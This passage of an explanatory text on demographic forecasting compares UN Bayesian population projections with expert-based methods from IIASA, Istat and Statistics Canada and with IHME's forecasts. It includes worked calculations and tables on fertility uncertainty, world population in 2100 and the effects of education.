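China and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are near the two extremes of projected population change. China's population is projected to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million in 2100, according to the Los Angeles Times article *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). The United Nations projects that the Congolese population will double between 2024 and 2054, which requires average growth of 2.3 per cent a year. India's population, now about as large as China's, is projected to peak at about 1.7 billion in the early 2060s and then shrink by 12 per cent, according to the UN report quoted in the Indian newspaper Udayavani. That would leave India with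 about 1.5 billion people, more than twice as many as China.

The UN Population Division puts the probability that world population peaks this century at 80 per cent, because the total peaks before 2100 in about 1,600 of its 2,000 trajectories. In 2013 the estimated probability was around 30 per cent. The Division attributes the earlier peak partly to lower-than-expected fertility in some of the largest countries, particularly China.

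A change this large does not by itself mean that the earlier probability was wrong. Well-calibrated probabilities should change as new data arrive, but not in a predictable direction. Under that condition, an event first given a 30 per cent probability has up to a 37.5 per cent chance (0.30/0.80) of later being given 80 per cent. The Division also revised its models during those years, so not all of the change came from new data.

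### Comparing the intervals with the half-child variants

The high variant assumes that fertility in every country will stay half a child above its medium path. A calculation with rounded numbers shows how unlikely this is.

Suppose that each country's average TFR over a 25-year period has an 80 per cent interval of half a child either side of the forecast. The standard deviation is then 0.39, and the chance that the forecast is at least half a child too low is 10 per cent. If errors in successive periods are independent, the chance that the forecast average over 75 years is too low by that much is only 1.3 per cent. Real errors persist from one period to the next, so the true chance lies between 1.3 and 10 per cent.

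Averaging over countries reduces the chance much further. With 200 equally large countries and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the standard deviation for the world is about a third of that for one country. The chance of an average error of half a child in a single 25-year period is then about 1 in 27,000. China and India make up so much of the total, and a mistake in the shared world distributions affects so many countries together, that the real chance is higher, though still far below 10 per cent.

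Statistics Norway's low and high variants, which keep the rates low or high in every year, gave populations of 5.18 and 7.09 million for 2060. *Can We Rely on Projections of the Immigrant Population* gives an 80 per cent interval of 5.50 to 6.77 million, a third narrower, from simulations in which a year of high fertility could be followed by one of low fertility. Norway's variants also raise or lower life expectancy and migration along with fertility, which the UN's do not.

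For individual countries, the half-child variants can be too narrow or too wide. Judged by the 2011 fertility model's 80 per cent intervals for the middle of the century, half a child was too little for Mozambique and twice as much as needed for Italy. The effect of half a child on births also varies widely between countries. Population Connection puts China's TFR at 1.01, so at today's level the low variant would cut births roughly in half. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where women have four or more children on average, it would cut them by an eighth at most.

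The high, medium and low variants all contain the same number of people aged 77 or older in 2100, because everyone in that group was born before the projection starts and the variants use the same death rates and migration. An analyst who used them to judge the risks to a pension system would see uncertainty about future contributors but none about the oldest pensioners. The probabilistic projections also include uncertainty about how long people will live.

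### Uncertainty that the simulations leave out

All 2,000 trajectories for a country start from the same population. If a census missed 3 per cent of the inhabitants and the Division did not correct for it, every trajectory starts 3 per cent too low. This matters most in short forecasts, because by 2100 other errors are usually much larger. Norway's 80 per cent interval for 2030 extends only about 1.6 per cent either way, so in a country with equally predictable births and deaths, a 3 per cent census error would put the true population outside the interval from the first year.

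The simulations allow for errors in past fertility but treat past mortality and migration as known, although in many countries the migration estimate is what remains of the population change between two censuses after demographers account for births and deaths. Raftery and colleagues wrote that their earlier version left out uncertainty in the starting population, the sex ratio at birth, and the age patterns of fertility and mortality, among other things, but they thought these omissions had not badly affected calibration.

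Fertility, life expectancy and migration rates come from separate models, so a trajectory with unusually low fertility is no more likely than others to have high life expectancy or heavy emigration. The models are linked only in the number of migrants, because the program multiplies each trajectory's migration rate by that trajectory's population. A trajectory with many births therefore has more emigrants at a given rate.

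This independence can make the intervals too wide or too narrow, depending on what drives the changes. Better schooling for girls tends to reduce both births and deaths, which have opposite effects on population size, so the intervals would be too wide. A long war increases both deaths and emigration, which each reduce the population, so the intervals would be too narrow.

Suppose uncertainty about fertility gives a country's projected population in 2100 a standard deviation of 15 per cent, and uncertainty about mortality gives it one of 5 per cent. If the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is 15.8 per cent. It would be 13.2 per cent if their effects on population had a correlation of −0.5, and 18.0 per cent if the correlation were +0.5. Even strong dependence would change the width of the interval by only about a sixth, because fertility contributes most of the uncertainty.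 The effect could be larger in a country where migration matters as much as births.

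## How projections are built from expert judgement

A cohort-component calculation works the same way whatever the source of its future rates. In an expert-based projection, analysts derive the probability distributions of these rates from specialists' answers. *Using Expert Elicitation to Build Long-Term Projection Assumptions* (Dion, Galbraith and Sirag, 2020) describes such judgement as valuable where good data are lacking, causes are poorly understood or trends look random. Low fertility meets at least one of these conditions, because its causes are poorly understood.

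### From a stated range to a simulated path

Wolfgang Lutz, Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov made the first probabilistic projections of world population at IIASA in 1996. Lutz, Sanderson and Andruchowitz (2017), in *Moving Frontiers in Population Forecasting and Aging*, reprint the main papers and describe how the method began. The team had low, central and high values for fertility, mortality and migration, which gave 27 combinations for each world region. On a graph, the 27 population lines were crowded in the middle and sparse at the edges, like a normal distribution. Scherbov then reprogrammed the software to draw the rates at random from normal distributions.

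For the version published in 1997, a group of demographers agreed on ranges for 2030–2035 that they thought would cover 90 per cent of possible outcomes. The range for the TFR was 1.3 to 2.1 in Europe and 2.0 to 4.0 in Africa. To convert a range into a standard deviation, the analyst divides half the range's width by a number that depends on the stated probability. The table shows this calculation for a range of half a child on either side of the central value.

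| Stated probability | Divide half the range by | Standard deviation (children) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 67% | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 0.30 |

The stated probability therefore matters as much as the range. In 2017 Lutz recalled that the ranges covered 80 per cent, but the 1997 paper gives 90. Treating the same range as an 80 per cent interval instead of a 90 per cent one makes the standard deviation 28 per cent larger.

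The 1997 method used one random number to fix a region's position within its fertility range at all the chosen dates, and joined the dates with straight lines. A region that began with unusually high fertility in a simulation kept it for the whole century. In 2001 the team replaced the lines with a time-series process:

f(t) = m(t) + σ × [u(t) + u(t−1) + … + u(t−30)] / √31

Here m(t) is the central value for year t, σ is the standard deviation derived from the experts' range, and each u is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Where the TFR was below 2, the team assumed an 80 per cent chance that it would lie within half a child of the central value, so σ is 0.39. Where it was above 3, they assumed the same chance that it would lie within one child, so σ is 0.78.

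Suppose the central value is 1.7 and the latest 31 draws add up to 4.0. Each unit of the sum adds 0.39/√31 = 0.07 of a child to the TFR, so the TFR is 1.7 + 4.0 × 0.07 = 1.98. The next year, a new draw replaces the oldest one. If the old draw was 0.5 and the new one is −0.6, the sum falls to 2.9 and the TFR to 1.90. Repeating this step produces a complete path, and the team generated 2,000 of them.

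Successive years share 30 of their 31 draws, which gives a correlation of 0.97. Years more than 30 apart share none, so a departure from the central path has no effect a generation later. Lutz and his co-authors chose 31 years partly because it is close to the length of a generation. They also cited a correlation of 0.96 between successive years in the twentieth-century United States.

This choice affects the uncertainty about population, even when the experts' range is the same. If σ stays at 0.39 for 75 years, a region's average TFR over that period has a standard deviation of 0.39 under the 1997 method but only 0.23 under the 2001 method, in which high and low periods partly cancel out. The team tested only smaller changes, replacing 31 draws with 21 or 41. The probability that North Africa's female population would peak by 2100 was 76 per cent with 31 draws, 79 per cent with 21 and 73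 per cent with 41.

Lutz and colleagues did not rely only on expert opinion to set their ranges. They also compared the results with the intervals that the National Research Council had derived from past UN forecast errors, and made their own at least as wide for major regions. They preferred to overstate uncertainty than understate it, because a narrower distribution would have strengthened their main finding that world population growth would probably end this century.

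### Arguments instead of numbers

The Wittgenstein Centre, a collaboration between IIASA and two other Austrian institutions, surveyed several hundred population experts for projections it published in 2014. The survey presented arguments about the forces behind fertility, mortality and migration. Respondents judged how likely each argument was to be true and how strongly it would then affect the rate in question, so an argument with a large effect but little chance of being true counted for little. Smaller groups of specialists discussed the results before the modellers settled on numbers for each country.

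Asking experts for arguments lets others challenge their reasoning, and forecasters have used this method to counter overconfidence. Someone still has to convert the rated arguments into a total fertility rate, which is the hardest step, and two modellers could choose different rates from the same ratings.

The centre also projects each country's population by level of education, because fertility and mortality differ between educational groups. Suppose women with secondary schooling have 2.2 children on average and other women have 5.0. If the share with secondary schooling rises from 40 to 80 per cent, the overall TFR falls from 3.9 to 2.8, even though fertility within each group stays the same. An analyst can therefore calculate how faster school expansion would affect population, provided the gap between the groups reflects schooling itself and not other differences between the women.

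These projections are scenarios without probabilities. Lutz writes that combining education with probabilistic forecasting is difficult because every educational group adds rates that need their own distributions, though he and Scherbov did so for India in 2004. He also criticises the UN's probabilistic projections for being unable to show the effect of a policy, since their intervals already include all possible policies. In 2004, he, Sanderson, Scherbov and Brian O'Neill proposed one remedy, which is to fix the part that a policy would change and simulate the rest. An analyst could, for example, lower fertility by half a child and keep the full uncertainty about mortality and migration.

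Climate researchers use the centre's projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a standard set of scenarios for social and economic development. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes Samir KC's extension to 2300, which covers 200 countries and territories and six levels of education. In the central scenario, fertility everywhere converges to 1.75 children per woman, with variants of 1.50 and 2.00. KC left out one of the five pathways because it assumes lasting inequality, which conflicts with convergence. The long-run fertility level largely determines the projected population in 2300, but it is an assumption about a period for which nobody has relevant data.

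### Conditional questions

Experts can say what fertility they expect in 2050 and in 2080, but few could say how strongly the two are correlated. In *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions* (2012), Billari, Graziani and Melilli solve this problem by asking experts what fertility they expect in the later year if it reaches a given level in the earlier one. Italy's statistical office, Istat, developed its projections around this method with researchers from Bocconi University.

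According to Istat's *Nota metodologica* (2026), 108 experts completed the latest questionnaire in the first quarter of 2026. About half worked at universities and most of the others at public research bodies. The experts had 25 years of experience on average and answered five questions about each rate.

| Question about the TFR | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Central value in 2050 | 1.25 |
| High value in 2050 | 1.39 |
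| Central value in 2080 if it is 1.25 in 2050 | 1.31 |
| Central value in 2080 if it is 1.39 in 2050 | 1.49 |
| High value in 2080 if it is 1.25 in 2050 | 1.52 |

The published variances imply that Istat treats a high value as having a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded. The standard deviation for 2050 is then (1.39 − 1.25)/1.28 = 0.11. The third and fourth answers show that an extra 0.14 of a child in 2050 raises the expected value for 2080 by 0.18, or 1.29 times as much. The last answer gives the uncertainty that would remain in 2080 if the 2050 value were known: (1.52 − 1.31)/1.28 = 0.16. The total standard deviation for 2080 is

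√[(1.29 × 0.109)² + 0.164²] = 0.216

and the correlation between the two years is 1.29 × 0.109/0.216 = 0.65. No expert had to state either figure. The calculation can also produce a negative correlation, for instance if experts expect a period of high immigration to be followed by low immigration.

To simulate a path, Istat first draws a TFR for 2050. If the draw is one standard deviation above the centre, the TFR is 1.36 and the expected value for 2080 becomes 1.45. A second draw, half a standard deviation below that expected value, gives 1.37 for 2080. Istat then fits a smooth curve through 1.18, 1.36 and 1.37, and repeats the process 3,000 times. It reports using MCMC for the draws, although a computer can draw from a two-variable normal distribution directly. To obtain regional values, it multiplies each region's own projection by the ratio of the simulated to the projected national value,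 so in each simulation all regions are above or below their projections together.

The Italian panel expects a departure from the central path to grow by 29 per cent between 2050 and 2080, whereas in the UN's 2011 model for low fertility, only 55 per cent of a departure would remain after 30 years. The panel's view is closer to the low-fertility trap, in which small families lead to smaller ones.

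### Combining many experts

Istat averages the answers to each question and calculates the variance from the averages, so disagreement between experts has no effect on the intervals. Statistics Canada's method has a similar effect, although it collects a full probability distribution from each expert. The experts see a graph of their distribution as they answer and can adjust it. According to its *Population Projections for Canada (2025 to 2075), Provinces and Territories* (2026), Statistics Canada then combines the distributions by quantile, so the pooled 10th percentile, for example, comes from the experts' own 10th percentiles.

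Suppose one expert expects a TFR of 1.1 and another 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their 80 per cent ranges are 0.97–1.23 and 1.37–1.63. Averaging the limits gives 1.17–1.43. This range is no wider than either expert's and is centred on values that both consider unlikely. Treating each expert as equally likely to be right gives 1.02–1.58, which is more than twice as wide. Averaging the limits is reasonable if the experts differ only by random error around a common view, but it understates the uncertainty if they hold different theories about fertility.

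In the 2025 Canadian survey, the pooled distribution from 19 experts had a median TFR of 1.27 for 2050, with an 80 per cent range of 1.05 to 1.49. Most agreed that fertility would stay low or fall further without significant intervention. They mentioned the cost of living, later parenthood, and the possibility that a new generation would see small families as normal. Their agreement is weaker evidence than 19 independent forecasts would be, because the experts draw on the same data and research.

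Other offices give their panels less influence. Statistics Canada describes a British panel of about ten scholars who provide 67 per cent intervals and discuss the assumptions with the Office for National Statistics. The office seeks the full range of views but makes the final decisions itself.

### Overconfidence and anchoring

Experts tend to state ranges that are too narrow, especially when recent trends have been stable. Billari and colleagues allowed for this in their first application, which treated Istat's official scenarios as expert opinion. They assumed that the range between the low and high scenarios covered only 50 per cent of outcomes. This makes the standard deviation 1.9 times as large as it would be if they had assumed 80 per cent.

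Even that correction was too small for Italian fertility. In the scenarios, the TFR rose from 1.33 in 2009 to 1.57 in 2030, with a high value of 1.70 for 2030. Under the 50 per cent reading, the standard deviation for 2030 is 0.13/0.67 = 0.19. Linear interpolation gives a forecast of 1.50 for 2024, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The observed value of 1.18 was 2.3 standard deviations below the forecast, which should happen about 1 per cent of the time. Under an 80 per cent reading, it would have been 4.4 standard deviations below. This is only one rate in one country, but Statistics Canada notes that fertility has generally fallen faster around the world than experts predicted.

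Experts have also been cautious in forecasting mortality. Billari and colleagues cite a finding that US experts systematically forecast smaller declines than those that followed. Demographers get little of the feedback that might correct such habits, because they may wait decades to check a forecast, whereas a weather forecaster can check one the next day.

Comparing Istat's two most recent panels is a way to look for anchoring, the tendency to keep estimates close to a starting figure such as the latest observed value. The *Nota metodologica* (2025) reports the answers 121 experts gave in early 2023, three years before the latest panel.

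| | Latest value, 2023 panel | Forecast for 2050 | Latest value, 2026 panel | Forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFR | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Men's life expectancy (years) | 80.3 | 84.3 | 81.5 | 84.2 |
| Immigrants per year (thousands) | 318 | 302 | 451 | 373 |
| Emigrants per year (thousands) | 158 | 136 | 189 | 169 |

The forecasts for fertility and migration moved with the latest figures. Fertility fell by 0.07 children per woman between the two reference years, and the forecast for 2050 fell by 0.13. The forecast for life expectancy hardly changed, although the latest value was 1.2 years higher. The earlier value was from 2021, during the pandemic, and the experts evidently judged that the loss would be temporary rather than simply copying the latest number. Staying close to the latest value is not always a mistake, because it is the best available forecast when a rate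 drifts at random.

The size of the revision is stronger evidence of overconfidence. The 2023 panel's variance for fertility in 2050 was 0.016, and the 2026 panel's was 0.012. If the two panels' answers were consistent, the difference of 0.004 would be the uncertainty that three years of news was expected to resolve. That implies a typical revision of √0.004 ≈ 0.06 children per woman, and the actual revision was about twice as large. Changes in the panel's membership may explain some of it, and one revision is not enough to establish a pattern.

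The way an office asks its questions may also affect how wide the experts' ranges are. Italy and Canada have similar fertility, and both panels were forecasting about 25 years ahead, but the Italian 80 per cent range is 0.28 children per woman wide and the Canadian one is 0.44. Canada's experts had to describe a whole distribution and look at it, while Italy's gave a central and a high value. Canada's experts may also have had good reasons to be less certain, so the comparison only suggests that the format matters.

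### A statistical model with a panel: projections to 2300

Economists who estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, need projections of emissions, and therefore of population, for centuries ahead. Raftery and Ševčíková extended the UN's method to 2300 for this purpose. Resources for the Future, a research organisation in Washington, convened a panel of demographers to review the results, and the modellers changed the projections in response.

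According to Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, the first version gave a 95 per cent interval of 1.66 to 2.23 for the world's TFR in 2300. The panel's main objection was that the lower limit was too high, because many countries are already below 1.66. That argument is incomplete, since a world average varies much less than the fertility of single countries. But the panel had identified a real weakness, because the UN's intervals for low fertility almost stop widening after a century or so. The result for 2300 therefore depends on whether the long-run level itself could change, which 70 years of data cannot show.

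A rough calculation shows how much depends on the lower limit. Suppose the world has 10 billion people in 2100, a generation lasts 30 years and replacement fertility is 2.1. Constant fertility from then on would give these populations in 2300, if mortality and the age structure did not matter:

| World TFR, 2100–2300 | Population in 2300 (billions) |
|---|---|
| 2.23 | 14.9 |
| 1.66 | 2.1 |
| 1.20 | 0.2 |

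After the review, Raftery and Ševčíková allowed lower fertility but assumed that the world's TFR would not drop below 1.2 or stay at that level for long. They reasoned that each generation would otherwise be about 40 per cent smaller than the last. This assumption is a judgement about how societies would respond to rapid decline, a response that the statistical model does not include. The final range for 2300 was 2 to 26 billion people. *Very Long-Term Probabilistic Population Projections*, the abstract of a talk on this work, says that the population will probably grow for most of this century, stabilise in the next and decline in the 23rd.

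In this hybrid, the data determine most of the projection for the coming decades, and the panel has more influence where the data provide little guidance. However, the final interval is no longer purely statistical. Researchers can test the projected pace of fertility decline by withholding part of the historical record, but they can't test the floor of 1.2 this way.

### Expert judgement in the UN's model

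The UN's method also depends on judgement. Expert panels use judgement to estimate future rates directly, while the UN's modellers use it to set the limits and rules that the model uses to produce those rates. These include the bounds on the pace of fertility decline, the rule for when the decline ends, the caps on long-run fertility and on gains in life expectancy, and the corrections for individual countries.

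The UN's former method relied more obviously on judgement, because an analyst picked a fixed curve for each country. Some of that judgement remained after the move to Bayesian models. Billari and colleagues describe a life expectancy model whose priors came partly from the UN's deterministic scenarios. Forecasts based on past errors usually depend on experts too, because the analyst adds the errors to a central projection that experts chose.

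A prior and an expert's range can express the same belief. *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* gives the example of a normal prior for a country's TFR with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which is equivalent to an 80 per cent range of 1.54 to 2.06. Enough data can move the estimate outside that range. But the UN's prior for the world average of long-run fertility has a hard upper limit of 2.1, so no amount of data could move the estimate above 2.1 unless the modellers changed the limit.

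Most judgements about parameters apply to every country in the same way, so an analyst cannot adjust one country's forecast without leaving a visible exception. But their consequences are harder to see than those of a direct judgement about, for example, life expectancy in 2080. The cap on long-run gains can change a country's projected life expectancy in 2100 by almost ten years, which few readers of the UN's methodology would guess.

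## Where the statistical and the expert projections differ

In 2001 and 2014, demographers using the two approaches published very different probabilities that world population would peak before 2100. *The End of World Population Growth* (Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov, 2001) used experts' ranges to calculate a chance of about 85 per cent. In 2014, Patrick Gerland, Adrian Raftery and colleagues at the UN and several universities applied the Bayesian models in *World population stabilization unlikely this century*. Raftery put the chance that growth would continue throughout the century at 70 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Chance of Global Population Stability by 2100 at 30%*, which leaves 30 per cent for a peak. The UN's estimate of the chance of a peak was about 23 per cent in 2015 and 80 per cent in the 2024 revision, so the two approaches now almost agree.

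### World population in 2100

Lutz, Butz and colleagues (2014) replied to Gerland and colleagues on IIASA's blog and set out a new medium scenario. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington takes a third approach, forecasting fertility from education and contraception. Vollset and colleagues published IHME's first full projections in 2020, in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*.

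| Projection | Peak (billions) | 2100 (billions) | Interval for 2100 | Chance of a peak by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIASA, 2001 | 9.0 around 2070 | 8.4 | 5.6–12.1 (80%) | 85% |
| Gerland and colleagues, 2014 | None before 2100 | 10.9 | 9.6–12.3 (80%) | 30% |
| IIASA, 2014 | 9.4 around 2070 | 9.0 | – | – |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 in 2064 | 8.8 | 6.8–11.8 (95%) | – |
| UN, 2024 | 10.3 in the mid-2080s | 10.2 | 9.0–11.4 (95%) | 80% |
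| IIASA, 2026 | About 10.2 around 2080 | About 10.0 | – | – |

IIASA's 2014 and 2026 projections are scenarios without probabilities. The 2026 figures follow from Samir KC's extension to 2300. IIASA projects 4.2 billion people in 2300, 58 per cent fewer than in 2100, which implies about 10.0 billion in 2100. It also projects a 2.4 per cent fall between the peak and 2100. Since 2014, IIASA's central figure for 2100 has risen by about a billion and the UN's has fallen by 0.7 billion, which has narrowed the gap between them from 1.9 billion to about 0.2 billion.

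The central projections for 2050 were always closer together than those for 2100. In 2001, IIASA projected a 2050 world population of 8.8 billion, with an 80 per cent interval of 7.4 to 10.4 billion. In 2014 it projected 9.2 billion. The UN now projects about 9.7 billion.

The probability of a peak has changed much more than the population totals because it depends on whether growth late in the century is slightly above or below zero. Suppose the growth rate in 2100 varies between simulations with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If it averages +0.15 per cent a year, the population is shrinking in 31 per cent of simulations; if it averages −0.25 per cent, this rises to 80 per cent. With generations of 30 years, a difference of about a quarter of a child per woman would move the average that far.

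### Africa

Africa accounts for almost all of the gap between the 2001 and 2014 projections. Gerland and colleagues projected 4.2 billion Africans in 2100, according to Scientific American's *World Should Prepare for 11 Billion or More People*. Lutz and colleagues updated the starting fertility in their 2001 forecast and got medians of 1.54 billion for sub-Saharan Africa and 0.32 billion for North Africa. The projections differ by 2.3 billion for Africa and 2.5 billion for the world.

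The upper limits of the 80 per cent intervals for the two African regions add up to only 3.0 billion. Gerland and colleagues' median for Africa was therefore far above the range the earlier team considered likely, although their median for the world was inside the earlier team's interval for the world.

The two teams expected African fertility to fall at very different speeds. Lutz and colleagues assumed declines large enough to give sub-Saharan Africa a 73 per cent chance of reaching its peak population by 2100. The UN's model infers a country's future pace of decline partly from its past pace, which had been slow in Africa. Raftery, quoted by the University of Washington in 2013, said the UN's totals were higher because fertility decline in Africa had slowed or stalled more than the team had predicted.

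Fertility that starts to fall slowly may fall faster later. *Improving wellbeing and reducing future world population* describes a calculation that replaced the UN's fertility paths for sub-Saharan Africa with those of 21 other developing countries, including Bangladesh, China and Peru. This reduced the region's projected population in 2100 by 770 million and the world's from 11.2 to 10.4 billion. The reduction is about a third of the 2.3 billion gap for Africa, so the 2001 forecast required fertility to fall considerably faster than it had in those countries, or mortality to be higher.

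In 2014, the UN and IIASA projections differed most clearly for Nigeria. The UN projected that the country's population would grow from 160 million in 2010 to 914 million in 2100, whereas IIASA projected 576 million. This difference made up 18 per cent of the gap between the two world totals.

### China and India

For China, the UN assumed in 2014 that the TFR was 1.66 and would rise. Lutz and colleagues put it at about 1.5 in 2010 and expected it to fall to 1.4, following Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, where the TFR was between 1.0 and 1.4.

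The UN has since moved towards IIASA's view. In 2013 it projected that China would have 1.1 billion people in 2100, but its 2024 revision projected 633 million, as reported in IntelliNews' *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected*. This reduction of almost half a billion equals about two thirds of the reduction in the UN's world total over the same period.

India accounts for little of the disagreement. The 2001 forecast projected a median of 2.0 billion people for South Asia in 2100. India had about three quarters of the region's people in 2000, and if it kept that share it would have about 1.5 billion, the same as in the UN's 2024 projection. Replacing the fixed curves with the Bayesian model also hardly changed India's projected fertility. Alkema and colleagues projected a median TFR of 1.83 for 2045–2050, compared with 1.85 under the old method.

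### Different starting points

Some of the gap arose from disagreement about current fertility. According to Lutz and colleagues, the UN assumed that fertility in Nigeria had stayed at 6 children per woman for a decade. A 2013 survey measured 5.5, a level the UN did not expect until 2020–2025. In Mali, a survey had already found 6.1 children per woman, which the UN expected only in 2025–2030.

One survey is not strong evidence of such a difference. In a 2018 study of past fertility, Liu and Raftery estimated that the random error in direct estimates from this kind of survey in Nigeria has a standard deviation of 0.38, so the difference of half a child is about 1.3 standard deviations. However, the UN later lowered its own estimate, and its 2019 revision put Nigeria's TFR at 5.4 in 2015–2020.

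Starting values matter much less when experts set the later values directly. Lutz and colleagues tested this by raising their starting fertility to match a UN reassessment. The median projection of world population in 2100 rose only from 8.41 to 8.45 billion, and the chance of a population peak fell from 86.0 to 85.7 per cent. Giving sub-Saharan Africa 10 per cent more people at the start raised the mean projection of world population in 2100 by about 2 per cent.

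In these tests, fertility returned to the experts' central path whatever its starting level. In the UN's model, an error in the starting level can affect the projection for the rest of the century, as in Pelletier's example of Uganda. Disagreement about recent data therefore matters more in a statistical projection than in an expert-based one.

### The long-run level of fertility

In 2001, the UN's long-range projection assumed that fertility would return to replacement level everywhere. Its medium scenario was almost identical to IIASA's median until mid-century but higher afterwards. Lutz and colleagues attributed the difference to the replacement-level assumption.

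The order has since reversed. The UN's 2024 projections for countries already in Phase III average 1.62 children per woman in 2100, whereas fertility in IIASA's central scenario converges to 1.75. But IIASA's higher figure has little effect before 2100 because low-fertility countries in the Wittgenstein Centre's projections reach it only in 2200, as Vollset and colleagues note. If a country's TFR rose in a straight line from 1.3 in 2024 to 1.75 in 2200, it would be 1.49 in 2100. If it moved towards 1.62 at the pace that Alkema and colleagues estimated, it would be 1.55 in 2100.

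Vollset and colleagues also object that the UN estimates how low fertility recovers using only countries where it rebounded, which leaves out Thailand, South Korea, Canada and Greece. They write that the UN's projections at that time had fertility rebounding to about 1.75 wherever it was below replacement. The UN's lower average in 2024 partly addresses this objection.

### The case for including education

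Lutz and his co-authors give education as another reason for IIASA's lower totals. In Nigeria, half of women aged 20–24 had secondary education in 2014, compared with a quarter of those aged 40–44. They argue that fertility should fall as the younger women replace the older ones, and that a projection that ignores this change will be too high.

The Bayesian modellers left education out partly because it is so hard to forecast. The UN's curves also capture part of its effect indirectly, because they are based on past fertility declines, and girls' schooling was expanding in many countries during those declines. Adding the full effect of schooling would count that part twice.

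*Bayesian Projections of Total Fertility Rate* (Liu and Raftery, 2024) presents a version of the UN's model that avoids this double counting. The model also appears in Liu's 2023 dissertation, *Statistical Methods for the Analysis and Prediction of Hierarchical Time Series Data*, which Raftery supervised. The model first estimates each country's curve in the usual way. It then estimates how much faster fertility fell when women's schooling, the use of modern contraception or income per person rose faster than expected. This second step uses 1,007 five-year observations from 114 countries, all with a TFR above 2.5. If schooling, contraceptive use and income rise at the expected pace, the projection is close to the UN's.

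Liu tested whether the extra information improves forecasts by hiding the period 2015–2020 for 97 countries.

| Model | Typical error (children) | Average width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| UN's model | 0.1215 | 0.80 |
| With education, contraception and income forecast too | 0.1234 | 0.83 |
| With their actual values for 2015–2020 | 0.1197 | 0.80 |

Even knowing the actual values of schooling, contraceptive use and income reduced the typical error by only 1.5 per cent. When these values also had to be predicted, as they do in practice, the error was slightly larger than the UN model's. The 95 per cent intervals contained 94 of the 97 outcomes in all three versions.

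This is fairly strong evidence that education adds little to forecasts five years ahead, but much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100. A girl who enters school today may still be having children in 30 years, so a five-year test misses most of the effect of her schooling on fertility.

### How much would faster schooling change?

Liu built the model to estimate what would happen if governments expanded schooling and family planning faster. Its scenarios use two of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, universal secondary education and universal access to family planning. The table gives medians, with 95 per cent intervals for sub-Saharan Africa's population.

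| Scenario | Sub-Saharan TFR, 2045–2050 | Sub-Saharan population, 2100 (billions) | Nigeria's population, 2100 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 3.17 | 3.97 (3.14–5.07) | 757 |
| Lower secondary education for all by 2030 | 2.99 | 3.72 (2.89–4.74) | 727 |
| Same, and modern methods meet 75% of demand for contraception | 2.87 | 3.48 (2.69–4.57) | 712 |
| Same, and no unmet need for contraception | 2.82 | 3.39 (2.52–4.43) | 689 |

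Reaching the targets in 2040 instead of 2030 makes little difference to population size at the end of the century. If modern contraceptive methods met 75 per cent of the demand for family planning, sub-Saharan Africa would then have 3.49 billion people with the later date and 3.48 billion with the earlier one.

In Liu's model, even universal lower secondary education by 2030 reduces Nigeria's population in 2100 by only 30 million. The 2014 UN and IIASA projections for Nigeria differed by 338 million. Either education explains much less of that gap than IIASA's demographers believed, or Liu's model understates its long-run effect.

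The models differ on whether education changes the level at which fertility settles or only how soon it gets there. Liu uses the UN's ordinary Phase III model in every scenario, so the TFRs converge later in the century. Nigeria's median TFR for 2095–2100 is 2.23 without new policy and 2.32 with universal schooling. The Wittgenstein Centre's projections assume that women with more schooling have fewer children, so expanding schooling can lower fertility for as long as that gap lasts, which can be much longer than in Liu's scenarios. Liu cites evidence that the link between education and fertility may be weaker where fertility is already low. This evidence supports some convergence but does not show that the effect disappears.

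In *Meeting the Sustainable Development Goals leads to lower world population growth*, Abel, Barakat and colleagues applied the same goals to the Wittgenstein Centre's model. According to Liu, they represented better access to contraception by lowering fertility within each educational group by 10 or 20 per cent. These percentages are assumptions, and the scenarios have no intervals.

### IHME's forecasts

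IHME's model forecasts the number of children that women born in a given year will have had by age 50. The main factors are women's education and the share of women who have contraception among those who need it. According to *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories*, a time-series term captures trends that these factors do not account for. The model then spreads each generation's births across the mothers' ages and adds up the rates for each calendar year to get the TFR.

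The main forecast in the 2024 version, *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, puts the world's total fertility rate at about 1.8 in 2050, whereas the UN expects the rate to fall to 2.1 only in the late 2040s. IHME also published scenarios in which countries meet particular goals.

| IHME scenario | World TFR, 2050 | World TFR, 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Education goal met by 2030 | 1.65 (1.40–1.92) | 1.56 (1.26–1.92) |
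| Contraception goal met by 2030 | 1.64 (1.39–1.89) | 1.52 (1.21–1.87) |
| Policies to encourage births | 1.93 (1.69–2.19) | 1.68 (1.36–2.04) |
| All three | 1.65 (1.40–1.92) | 1.62 (1.35–1.95) |

In IHME's forecasts, meeting the education goal lowers the world's TFR in 2050 by nearly 0.2 of a child. In Liu's model, universal schooling lowers the TFR of sub-Saharan Africa alone by about as much. IHME's forecasts therefore depend much more than Liu's on whether schooling itself lowers fertility.

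Liu reports two criticisms of the 2020 version. The demographers Stuart Gietel-Basten and Tomáš Sobotka questioned its assumptions and found some of its results implausible. Leontine Alkema, who developed the UN's fertility model, objected to IHME's measure of contraception, which is the share of need that is met. Suppose 40 of every 100 women need contraception and 20 use it. If those numbers rise to 60 and 30, contraceptive use has risen by 50 per cent, but the measure is still one half. It therefore cannot separate the effect of wanting fewer children from the effect of better access. Liu's model instead uses the share of women who use modern methods, which would rise from 20 to 30 per cent in this example.

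### Why the intervals differ in width

Forecasters disagree even more about how uncertain fertility is than about its most likely level. The table compares 80 per cent intervals for low-fertility populations around mid-century.

| Source | Population | Width (children) |
|---|---|---|
| Istat's expert panel, 2026 | Italy | 0.28 |
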